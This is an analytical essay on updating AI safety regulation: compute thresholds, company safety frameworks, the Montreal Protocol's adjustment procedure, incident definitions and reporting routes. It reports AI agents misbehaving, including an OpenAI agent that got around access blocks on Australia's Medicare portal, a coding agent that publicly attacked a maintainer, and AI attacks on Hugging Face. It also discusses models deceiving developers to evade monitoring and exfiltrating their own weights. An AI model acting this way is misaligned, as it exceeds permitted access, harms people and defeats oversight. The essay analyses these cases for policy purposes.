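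The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took a little over nine months to write. Independent chairs began work with nearly a thousand participants in September 2024, and the Commission published the text in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate review of the code "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge, but the article sets no interval. Signing is voluntary, so a much stricter second version could have fewer signatories. Meta refused to sign the first version, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

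Technical standards take even longer to change. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023 but did not cite the first harmonised one, EN 18286:2026, in the EU's Official Journal until 14 October 2026 (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). It describes how providers of high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, can run a quality management system and monitor their products after sale. Its use is voluntary, but a provider that applies it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A later edition should take less time than the first, but it would still need drafting, a public enquiry, a vote and a new citation. European standards bodies normally review a standard every five years.

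Who can change a rule depends partly on whether it is a standard or a test method. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates standards, which contain the requirements, from assessment procedures, which define how to check each requirement, and from the tools and metrics that evaluators use. It assigns standards and assessment procedures to standards organisations, and the tools to academia, researchers and industry. For high-impact AI, safety institutes write many of the test methods themselves and can revise them without a vote.

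That freedom is greater than it looks, because a new test can change a rule's effect without changing its text. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that gives significant help with making a biological weapon. If evaluators get better at drawing out models' abilities, they will find that more models break the rule, even though legislators haven't changed its wording. UA.News reported that under the California proposals, licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, which would leave much of this discretion with private auditors.

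### Frameworks that companies revise themselves

A company's safety framework is its published policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind promises to update its framework at least once a year, and Microsoft commits to reviewing its own every six months. Some reviews are now required by law or contract. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each new version that explains what they changed and why.

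*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks varied in their commitments to keep checking for change. Anthropic tied its capability evaluations both to fixed intervals and to growth in computing power, and Naver, a South Korean company, promised an evaluation every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, but seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on this criterion. Ten had little or no process for adding newly discovered dangers to their risk models, so their reviews might only re-examine the dangers already listed.

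Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, issued new versions during the study, and both weakened some commitments. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers documents and "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rates. Its next version kept the idea but dropped the number and referred to "historical rates". It also replaced three named oversight councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

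Neither company published a change log, so outsiders could not tell whether it had changed its rules because it had learned something or because it had relaxed its standards. The researchers caution that two companies are a small sample and that a firm can strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public text. When version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, the company published its reasoning at length, so critics could at least dispute it.

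Stelling and colleagues conclude that such frameworks currently work better as tools for internal learning than as promises outsiders can enforce. Yet legislators have begun to rely on them as promises. Under SB 53, a developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law sets the topics a framework must cover, and the developer decides what to say about them. If the developer loosens a commitment, it must explain the change within 30 days, but nobody outside the company has to approve it.

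### Changing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original training run. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

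A compute threshold is useful because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, and the figure is much harder to dispute than a judgement about danger. Training compute was also a fair guide to capability while companies improved their models mainly through larger training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this period might be ending as companies turned to methods such as "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while answering. A threshold based on training compute does not count that computation.

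On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that better algorithms accounted for much of the recent progress. He added that the rules had not covered the Hugging Face incident because of the 10²⁶ threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. In that incident an AI system attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

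A fixed compute threshold can quickly go out of date. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor g each year, a threshold T₀ has to fall to T₀/gᵗ after t years to catch the same capability. With g = 3, chosen only for illustration, the 10²⁶ threshold that Newsom signed into law in September 2025 would need to be about 2.7 × 10²⁵ now and about 8 × 10²⁴ by January 2028.

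If legislators instead want to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. This is the main disagreement between Anthropic, which has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, and David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser. In October, a draft federal bill with a 10²⁵ threshold was circulating. Sacks, who says Anthropic wrote the bill, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that such a threshold could burden smaller developers and so help better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which put leading models at roughly 10²⁷.

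Kaplan's disclosure makes that last figure a less reliable guide to where the frontier is, at least for one leading company. The point about costs still holds, but it has less force in California, where the revenue test would exempt a small developer that crossed a lower line from most of the duties. McCandlish expects a lower line to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains more efficiently. Outsiders can't check this, because the laboratories mostly keep their training figures secret.

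The Department of Technology could recommend a lower number or a different measure. An argument between laboratories gives reason for caution about changing the measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed an industry speed limit based on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137 on a general index of capability, where o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have caught the weaker model first.

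Kaplan prefers a mixture of capability scores measured after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. These measures are closer to the danger, but most are available only once the model exists. The department must consider how early a developer can know that the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two. A sensible recommendation might therefore keep a lower compute threshold as a first filter and add capability tests for models near it.

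The department's recommendations become law only if a legislator introduces a bill, committees in both houses pass it, at least 41 of the 80 members of the Assembly and 21 of the 40 senators vote for it, and Becerra signs it. If that happens in the autumn of 2027, the new definition takes effect on 1 January 2028, nearly thirteen months after Kaplan's disclosure. An urgency bill could take effect within a few months, but it would need 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Neither kind of bill would change the laws of New York and Illinois, which have also enacted frontier-AI oversight, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

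California twice came close to adopting a quicker procedure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts of the law let the Attorney General redefine its scope by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed replacing that power with a yearly report to the legislature among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Before that, California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models.

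Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, he wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". SB 1047 included a faster way to update its rules than the bill he signed a year later.

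A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but is not a frontier model under California's SB 53. If the Commission came to think that 10²⁵ was too high, it could lower the threshold by delegated act, and the change would take effect unless opponents assembled a majority against it. In California, a change needs a majority in favour.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

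Treaties are usually harder to change than statutes, because each country has to ratify the new text. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, found a way round this. They separated the list of controlled chemicals, which the parties can extend only by an amendment that countries ratify, from the schedule for cutting each chemical on the list. The parties can tighten the schedule by a procedure called adjustment:

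1. At least every four years, the parties assess whether the controls are adequate. At least a year beforehand they convene panels of experts, which now cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.
2. The panels report to the parties within a year. They describe the evidence and the options but do not set the controls.
3. Any party may propose an adjustment based on the assessment. The treaty's secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
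4. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that it has a majority among developing countries and a majority among the rest.
5. The treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies every party. Six months later, unless the parties have chosen another date, the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

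The parties soon used this procedure. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Evidence that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole grew stronger soon afterwards. In 1990 the parties adjusted the schedule to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding new chemicals took longer because it required an amendment. The parties agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, but the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022.

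The panels' influence comes only from their expertise, and only governments can make binding decisions. A country that cannot accept an adjustment can leave the treaty with a year's notice. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, which suggests that the possibility of a vote mainly serves to pressure the last few holdouts.

Conditions also favoured the ozone treaty. A few dozen companies made most of the chemicals, industry found substitutes, and a tonne of CFC does much the same damage whoever releases it. Training compute can be counted too, but Kaplan's figures show that an operation in 2026 yields more capability than one in 2023. An AI version of the procedure would therefore need to let the parties adjust the unit of measurement as well as the numerical limit, which would give them more power than the ozone treaty does.

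### Fixed principles and adjustable details

The case for this division of labour is that legislatures are good at settling questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear and who must pay to reduce it. The answers stay valid for years. Legislatures are badly placed, however, to track facts that change every few months. A law can therefore fix its purpose, the people it covers, the limits on officials' powers and the procedure for change, and leave numbers and methods to a body that follows the evidence. The EU's treaties apply a version of this principle by letting legislators delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law and requiring them to state the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegated power.

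Critics answer that moving a threshold is a significant change. If an official lowers it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, more companies acquire duties even though no elected representative voted for the change. This is a strong objection to an open-ended power, and American courts have taken a similar one seriously. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that US courts could enforce, and it saw constitutional problems in treating them as such. Adjusted phase-out dates raised less difficulty because Congress had already ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to follow the treaty when its schedule became stricter.

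Elected politicians can keep control of a delegated power if they can easily block or withdraw it. The Commission's power over the 10²⁵ figure formally meets this condition, but few members of a parliament will master the technical case against a delegated act in three months. The veto therefore protects best against changes that affected companies or campaigners notice and oppose. A legislature could also limit how far a body may change a number without new legislation, for example to a factor of ten in either direction.

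Companies also object that adjustable rules make obligations unstable. A laboratory may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run months before it finishes, and lowering a threshold partway through changes the cost of the run. The usual answer is to give notice, as the Montreal procedure does with six months before the meeting and normally six months after it. A legislature could also exempt runs already under way from new duties that apply before training, while keeping duties on release. These measures make obligations more predictable but lengthen the update lag, which is tolerable when a threshold drifts gradually and much less so when a danger is sudden. For sudden dangers, the California experts proposed a separate procedure in which officials could order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, subject to court review. Officials would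 afterwards have to investigate and update the state's safety guidance.

Supporters of strict rules should worry most that whatever makes a rule easy to tighten also makes it easy to loosen. The revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind are examples from the bottom of the ladder, and a new administration could use a delegated power to loosen rules too. Even the Montreal parties relaxed a schedule slightly in 2018, when they allowed developed countries to keep small amounts of older refrigerant chemicals after 2020 for more uses, such as existing fire-protection equipment.

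One remedy is a ratchet, which lets a rule be tightened but never loosened. American law, for example, bars the Department of Energy from weakening its energy efficiency standards for appliances. A ratchet suits products such as refrigerators, whose efficiency only improves, but early AI rules will include some mistakes. A body that can never undo a mistake will also hesitate to tighten a rule on early evidence, when acting would help most. A milder arrangement would let a stricter threshold take effect unless the legislature objected, as in Europe, but require published reasons and a vote in favour to loosen one.

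## What counts as an incident

The main AI laws do not define "incident" itself. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act each define a narrower, more serious category and require it to be reported. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the researchers who run incident databases use wider terms, which oblige nobody to report. A failure that falls outside the legal definition can recur for years before the body that revises the rules hears of it.

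### Five definitions

In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition includes minor harm, but only if the harm has already occurred.

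The AI Incident Database, a public archive to which anyone can submit a report, covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". Its editors can therefore record a case before anyone has proved that AI caused the harm, or one in which the harm never happened. This broad definition works for an archive because a mistaken entry does little damage, but a law that fines companies for not reporting needs a more precise one.

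The EU's term is "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the AI Act covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

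California's term is "critical safety incident", and it applies only to frontier models. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results (weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever holds them can run the model);
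- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The second kind depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, under which "a single incident" must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion. Only the fourth kind requires no harm. New York's legislators first planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, uses California's four categories almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance and risk publisher IRMI.

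| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Does it cover near misses? | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes | No | None |
| AI Incident Database | No | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes, though a breach of rights law can be enough | No | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a breach that affects people in several member states |
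| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Yes, in three of four categories | Only deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | Yes, in three of four categories | Only deception by a model | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves room to argue about when suspicion became discovery. New York's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, promotes this as an improvement on California. In the EU, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link is reasonably likely, and the final deadline runs from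 when it became aware of the incident. Under *Article 73*, in the European Commission's online edition of the reporting rules, a provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

The EU's incident-reporting deadlines may apply to almost nobody for another year. Article 73 takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it covers only providers of high-risk systems. Amendments in 2026 delayed the rules for those systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to a summary by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the delayed rules. Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious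 incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider filing such a report an admission of wrongdoing.

### Near misses, hazards and standing conditions

An incident, in the ordinary sense, is an identifiable event that did harm. A near miss is an identifiable event that could have done serious harm but did not. For example, security researchers entered an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, the digital keys that let software act for a user. A criminal could have done the same. A hazard is a possible source of harm that has not yet led to an event, such as a weakness in a model that nobody has exploited. The OECD defines hazards more broadly, to include near misses.

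A standing condition is the reverse of a near miss, because harm occurs without an event that anyone could date. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for continuing, low-level harm across a large population. Such harm has no clear beginning and no single conversation that an investigator could isolate. For example, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

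The line between a near miss and an incident depends partly on what counts as harm. The AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide caused a near miss if nobody acted on the tip, and an incident if officers questioned an innocent person. Wasted police time falls in between. The AI Incident Database could record all of these cases, but the EU and Californian definitions would probably exclude most of them.

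International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules treat them as data for managing risk. But no binding AI framework has a general requirement for companies to report near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them.

### A test with ten cases

Gomez and colleagues asked whether written criteria pick out the incidents that deserve attention. They were interested in escalation to the international level, where governments would have to coordinate. They took 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of older fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight questions, which an assessor asks in order:

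1. Causation: did an AI system help cause the event, and how certain is that?
2. Scope: does existing law exclude the case, for instance because it is military?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Pattern: does the case share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the assessor treats the group as one case.
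5. Harm: did harm occur in a recognised category, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: does containing the problem require several countries?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted event reveal a weakness that other systems share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, assessors escalate the case at once, even if nobody has been harmed. They do the same for severe harm that spreads across borders. A revealing near miss, or a less severe case that matters to several countries, leads to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. Assessors discard all other cases, including those not caused by AI and those outside the scope. The researchers then applied the sequence to ten cases.

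| Case | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Users of xAI's Grok made non-consensual images, some of minors, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers entered Moltbook's database | Alert |
| Psychological harm | ChatGPT users showed signs of crisis; reports of hospital admissions and deaths followed | Escalate |
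| Hostile agent | A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
| Ricin plot | Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot in which nobody confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| Military targeting | The Israeli military reportedly used two AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
| Missed warning | OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user whose violent conversations its systems had flagged, and who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
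| Influence campaign | Russian military intelligence funded mass-produced fake news articles and media | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | A linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to absorb; in one audit, ten chatbots repeated it 33% of the time | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI role, such as the espionage campaign. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were harder to assess. Assessors could not say that the AI was necessary for the harm in any single conversation, and each image or conversation taken alone was too minor to escalate. The fourth question solved this by grouping them. By the severity scale's numerical descriptions, however, neither group passed level 3 in any category, although both reached it in several, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The researchers escalated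 both cases because they judged the harm as a whole to be severe, so other assessors using the same scale could have decided otherwise.

The researchers discarded the missed warning because AI was a possible means of detection and did not cause the shooting. That is reasonable for deciding whether governments need to coordinate an emergency response. But a body that revises protocols would want the file because, if the allegation is true, the case bears directly on when a company should call the police. A single definition of an incident cannot easily serve both purposes.

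A desk exercise of this kind can show that a rule has a gap, since one clear case that the rule misses is enough, but not how often cases are missed. The researchers chose the ten cases to cover particular kinds of risk, and all were already public, so the set contains nothing that everybody missed. They also designed and applied the criteria themselves, with some knowledge of how each case turned out. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and recommend exercises with several organisations taking part. None of the ten was a trivial complaint, so the test cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would raise. The researchers tested only their own criteria, and their findings about EU and Californian law come from comparing the legal texts with what the cases revealed.

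### Three layers and four faults

Gomez and colleagues concluded from the cases that a trigger depends on two layers beneath it. The bottom layer is data, meaning what somebody can detect. Above that are definitions, which settle what counts as an incident, how to score harm, and whether to count people, conversations or models. For example, a rule to report "severe psychological harm" has no effect until people agree what that means and someone holds records that could reveal it.

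Reporting duties cannot fill every gap in the data. Investigators identified the Russian influence campaign through intelligence work, journalism and media audits, and even complete data from every AI developer would not have exposed it.

The researchers also identified four design faults that lead to under-detection. Rules require confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier, have incidents assessed only one by one, set legal thresholds that nobody can test in practice, and are written as if every harm came from a discrete event.

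### Stolen weights with no known victim

Suppose a developer learns that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights of its best model, but nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone. This is not a critical safety incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both count weight theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU's Article 3(49) would cover the theft only if "serious harm to property" could include the loss of a secret, which is doubtful. The OECD's definition is harder still to apply, because a theft by hackers is not obviously the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. The AI Incident Database could record the theft as a near harm, but nobody would have to submit it.

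SB 53 contains two versions of this clause. The version in the law's whistleblower protections, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, also counts theft that causes property damage. Gomez and colleagues quote that version, so the gap in what developers must report is slightly wider than their paper suggests. If the model itself had smuggled out its weights by deceiving its developer, the fourth category might apply without any injury. A developer could therefore have to report the loss if a model caused it but not if a spy did.

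Waiting for a victim before counting a model's theft as an incident makes little sense. The developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next, and a hospital or power company that suffers an attack may not know which model was behind it. Nobody is well placed to notice that the legal condition has been met, and by the time it has, the best moment to warn others would have passed.

Public health uses a short list for such cases. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on outbreaks, a country must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the event is serious, unusual, at risk of spreading internationally, or likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions, and must report it if two answers are yes. The list removes the need for judgement where delay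 is most dangerous. Criterion 3 in the ten-case test is modelled on this list.

Gomez and colleagues would reserve this treatment for dangers with a narrow window for action, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm, and no single organisation able to see both the danger and its result. Stolen weights clearly meet the first and last conditions, but the probability of severe harm depends on who took them, since a thief might only want to study a competitor's product. AI events are also harder to confirm than smallpox, because a laboratory can confirm a smallpox case, while whether a model gave real help with a weapon is often a matter of expert opinion.

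SB 53 could be amended to require a report whenever a developer reasonably believes that someone has copied a model's weights out, while keeping the injury condition for mere access. Deleting the condition entirely would go too far, since "unauthorized access" could then include an employee who opened the wrong folder.

### Thousands of small harms with one cause

If a fraudster's AI agent took $10,000 from each of 150,000 people, the total of $1.5 billion would exceed California's property threshold. But the law requires the damage to arise from "a single incident" and does not specify whether 150,000 thefts by one agent are one incident or many. If they are many, each theft falls far below the threshold. The OECD's phrase "series of events" covers this case more easily. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count incidents when the same failure recurs or when harm from one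 model spreads across many people and products.

The AI Incident Database shows how much the counting can vary. The Grok deepfakes, with millions of images, are one entry. The Russian influence campaign has four entries, one of which also covers the poisoned training data.

Detailed rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in banks and other financial firms, require firms to group related incidents. Broadly, if incidents with the same apparent root cause occur at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria for a major incident, the firm must report them as one. Firms check for such repeats every month. The fourth question in the ten-case test adapts this rule and covers incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a common context.

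Grouping failures is harder for AI than for banking. A bank sees all of its own failures, but one model may operate inside thousands of products run by different companies, and each company sees only its own complaints. The body that receives the reports would therefore have to do the grouping. This is a fairly strong reason to have such a body and to let it collect reports of small harms, because it would have nothing to group if it received only severe cases.

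Legislators sometimes respond to many small harms without any incident report. The EU's amending law of 2026, published on EUR-Lex, bans AI systems made to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably do so without adequate safeguards. But deepfakes are visible, and many victims were willing to complain in public. An AI agent that overcharged customers by a few euros each might do more damage before anyone noticed a pattern.

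### Vague thresholds and harm without an event

Some legal thresholds are too vague to act as triggers. In the EU, a breach of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" is a serious incident, but a developer would need to list all those obligations, decide what breaches each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its data. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a 2024 paper, named uniform assessment of the "serious" threshold as a key difficulty. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance by 2 August 2025 but issued a draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka's summary, which covers the 2026 amendments, still describes the guidance as a draft. The draft (European Commission, 2025) also leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk.

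California's thresholds, by contrast, are easy to apply but so high that a breach affecting 10,000 users, with documented psychological harm, would fall far below them. DORA falls between the two, with numerical thresholds for several measures: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, at least two member states involved, or losses above €100,000.

If harm is continuous and worldwide, a trigger based on its presence fires either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and acts when losses exceed a set level. For chatbots, the trigger would be an abnormal rise in the rate or severity of harm, or a change in who suffers it.

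This requires developers to agree on categories, then measure continuously, and only then set limits. None of this is in place. OpenAI counted users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential" and found it in severe form in fewer than one in 1,000, with prevalence rising between late 2024 and late 2025. The two figures measure different things, so nobody can combine them into a baseline, and each comes from a one-time study. Until the categories match, each developer in effect sets its own baseline.

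The researchers do not dwell on one risk of this approach. A tolerance set at today's level treats that level as acceptable, and a slowly growing harm may never exceed the tolerance if the baseline rises with it. A body could fix the baseline for several years, or lower it on a schedule, as the Montreal Protocol did with limits on ozone-destroying chemicals.

### Revising the definition itself

Definitions are part of the safety rules, and some are easier to correct than others. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers each year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident". The Office of Emergency Services will send legislators a yearly report on critical incidents, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The law asks only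 for anonymised and aggregated information in that report. A short report might mean that little went wrong or that the definition excluded most of what did.

New York's arrangement is better for this purpose. From January 2028, the office that receives incident reports must include any recommended updates to the law in its yearly report. The staff who handle borderline reports, and reject some as outside the definition, can therefore propose new wording. In the EU, only the Parliament and the Council can change the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49). The 2026 amending law changed another definition in Article 3 and added new ones, but left this one as it was.

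Sidhu and colleagues note that most cases would now fall under "other" if the incident categories had been designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but that constant changes would make it impossible to compare one year with the next. Health statisticians face the same problem when they revise the list of causes of death, so they code a sample of deaths under both the old and new lists to measure the difference. An incident body could do the same with a sample of incidents.

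### Would wide definitions flood the body?

The main objection to counting near misses and small harms is that it would create more work for companies and for the officials who receive their reports, particularly if someone must read each one. Staff who face constant minor alerts may overlook a serious one, and companies might report everything to protect themselves legally. Some firms, such as banks and medical device makers, would also have to report the same event several times because they already answer to their own regulators. Latham & Watkins (2025) notes that the Commission's draft guidance covers this overlap.

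Supporters of wide reporting reply that officials can sort reports by severity. In nuclear power, operators and regulators rate events from 0 to 7, and the International Atomic Energy Agency asks countries to promptly share those rated 2 or above. Lower-rated events still go into national records, where analysts can look for patterns. Some AI laws already sort reports in simple ways. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Its form asks only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. To reduce duplication, the EU limits its AI reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights when other EU laws already require equivalent reports.

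The reply is sound on workload, but it depends on a severity scale that works, and the existing one handled psychological harm and loss of dignity badly in the ten-case test. Sorting by realised harm would also put every near miss at the bottom. The Moltbook breach scored only 2 or 3 for actual harm but 4 or 5 for potential harm, so officials need to rate both. Gomez and colleagues add that the same content can do much more damage to a child or a user with psychosis, and that severity scales ignore this even though developers already try to identify such users.

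A reporting system can cover many kinds of events without making every report compulsory. A legislature could require immediate notice of a few events, such as the theft of model weights, require reports of serious harm within days, and let companies send near misses in monthly batches with little detail. A small staff would then have a short list of urgent cases and a large searchable archive. The batches would be of little use if companies left out embarrassing cases, and developers, who see most near misses first, have the least incentive to report them.

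## How incidents reach the body

A developer can usually see that its AI system has gone wrong before anyone else can, so a body that revises safety rules depends heavily on what developers tell it. It can learn of an incident by five routes:

- a mandatory report, which a law obliges a company to make;
- a confidential voluntary report from a company or an employee;
- a disclosure by a whistleblower, an insider who goes to the authorities without the employer's permission;
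- a press story, or an entry in a database that outside researchers keep;
- the government's own monitoring of its networks and of AI models.

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. No Australian law required a report, and neither journalists nor the government's monitoring detected the intrusion. The government learned of it when OpenAI voluntarily reported it 84 days after the event.

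### The intrusion into the Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Researchers use the portal to get aggregate figures. It blocked the agent's access to some information, but the agent got around the blocks and reached files that were not public. OpenAI said the information included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

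| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face, and the company then starts a review of what its models have been doing |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare intrusion |
| Early September | Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a general government inbox |
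| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the intrusion and orders a rapid review |
| 10 November | The government publishes the review's recommendations |

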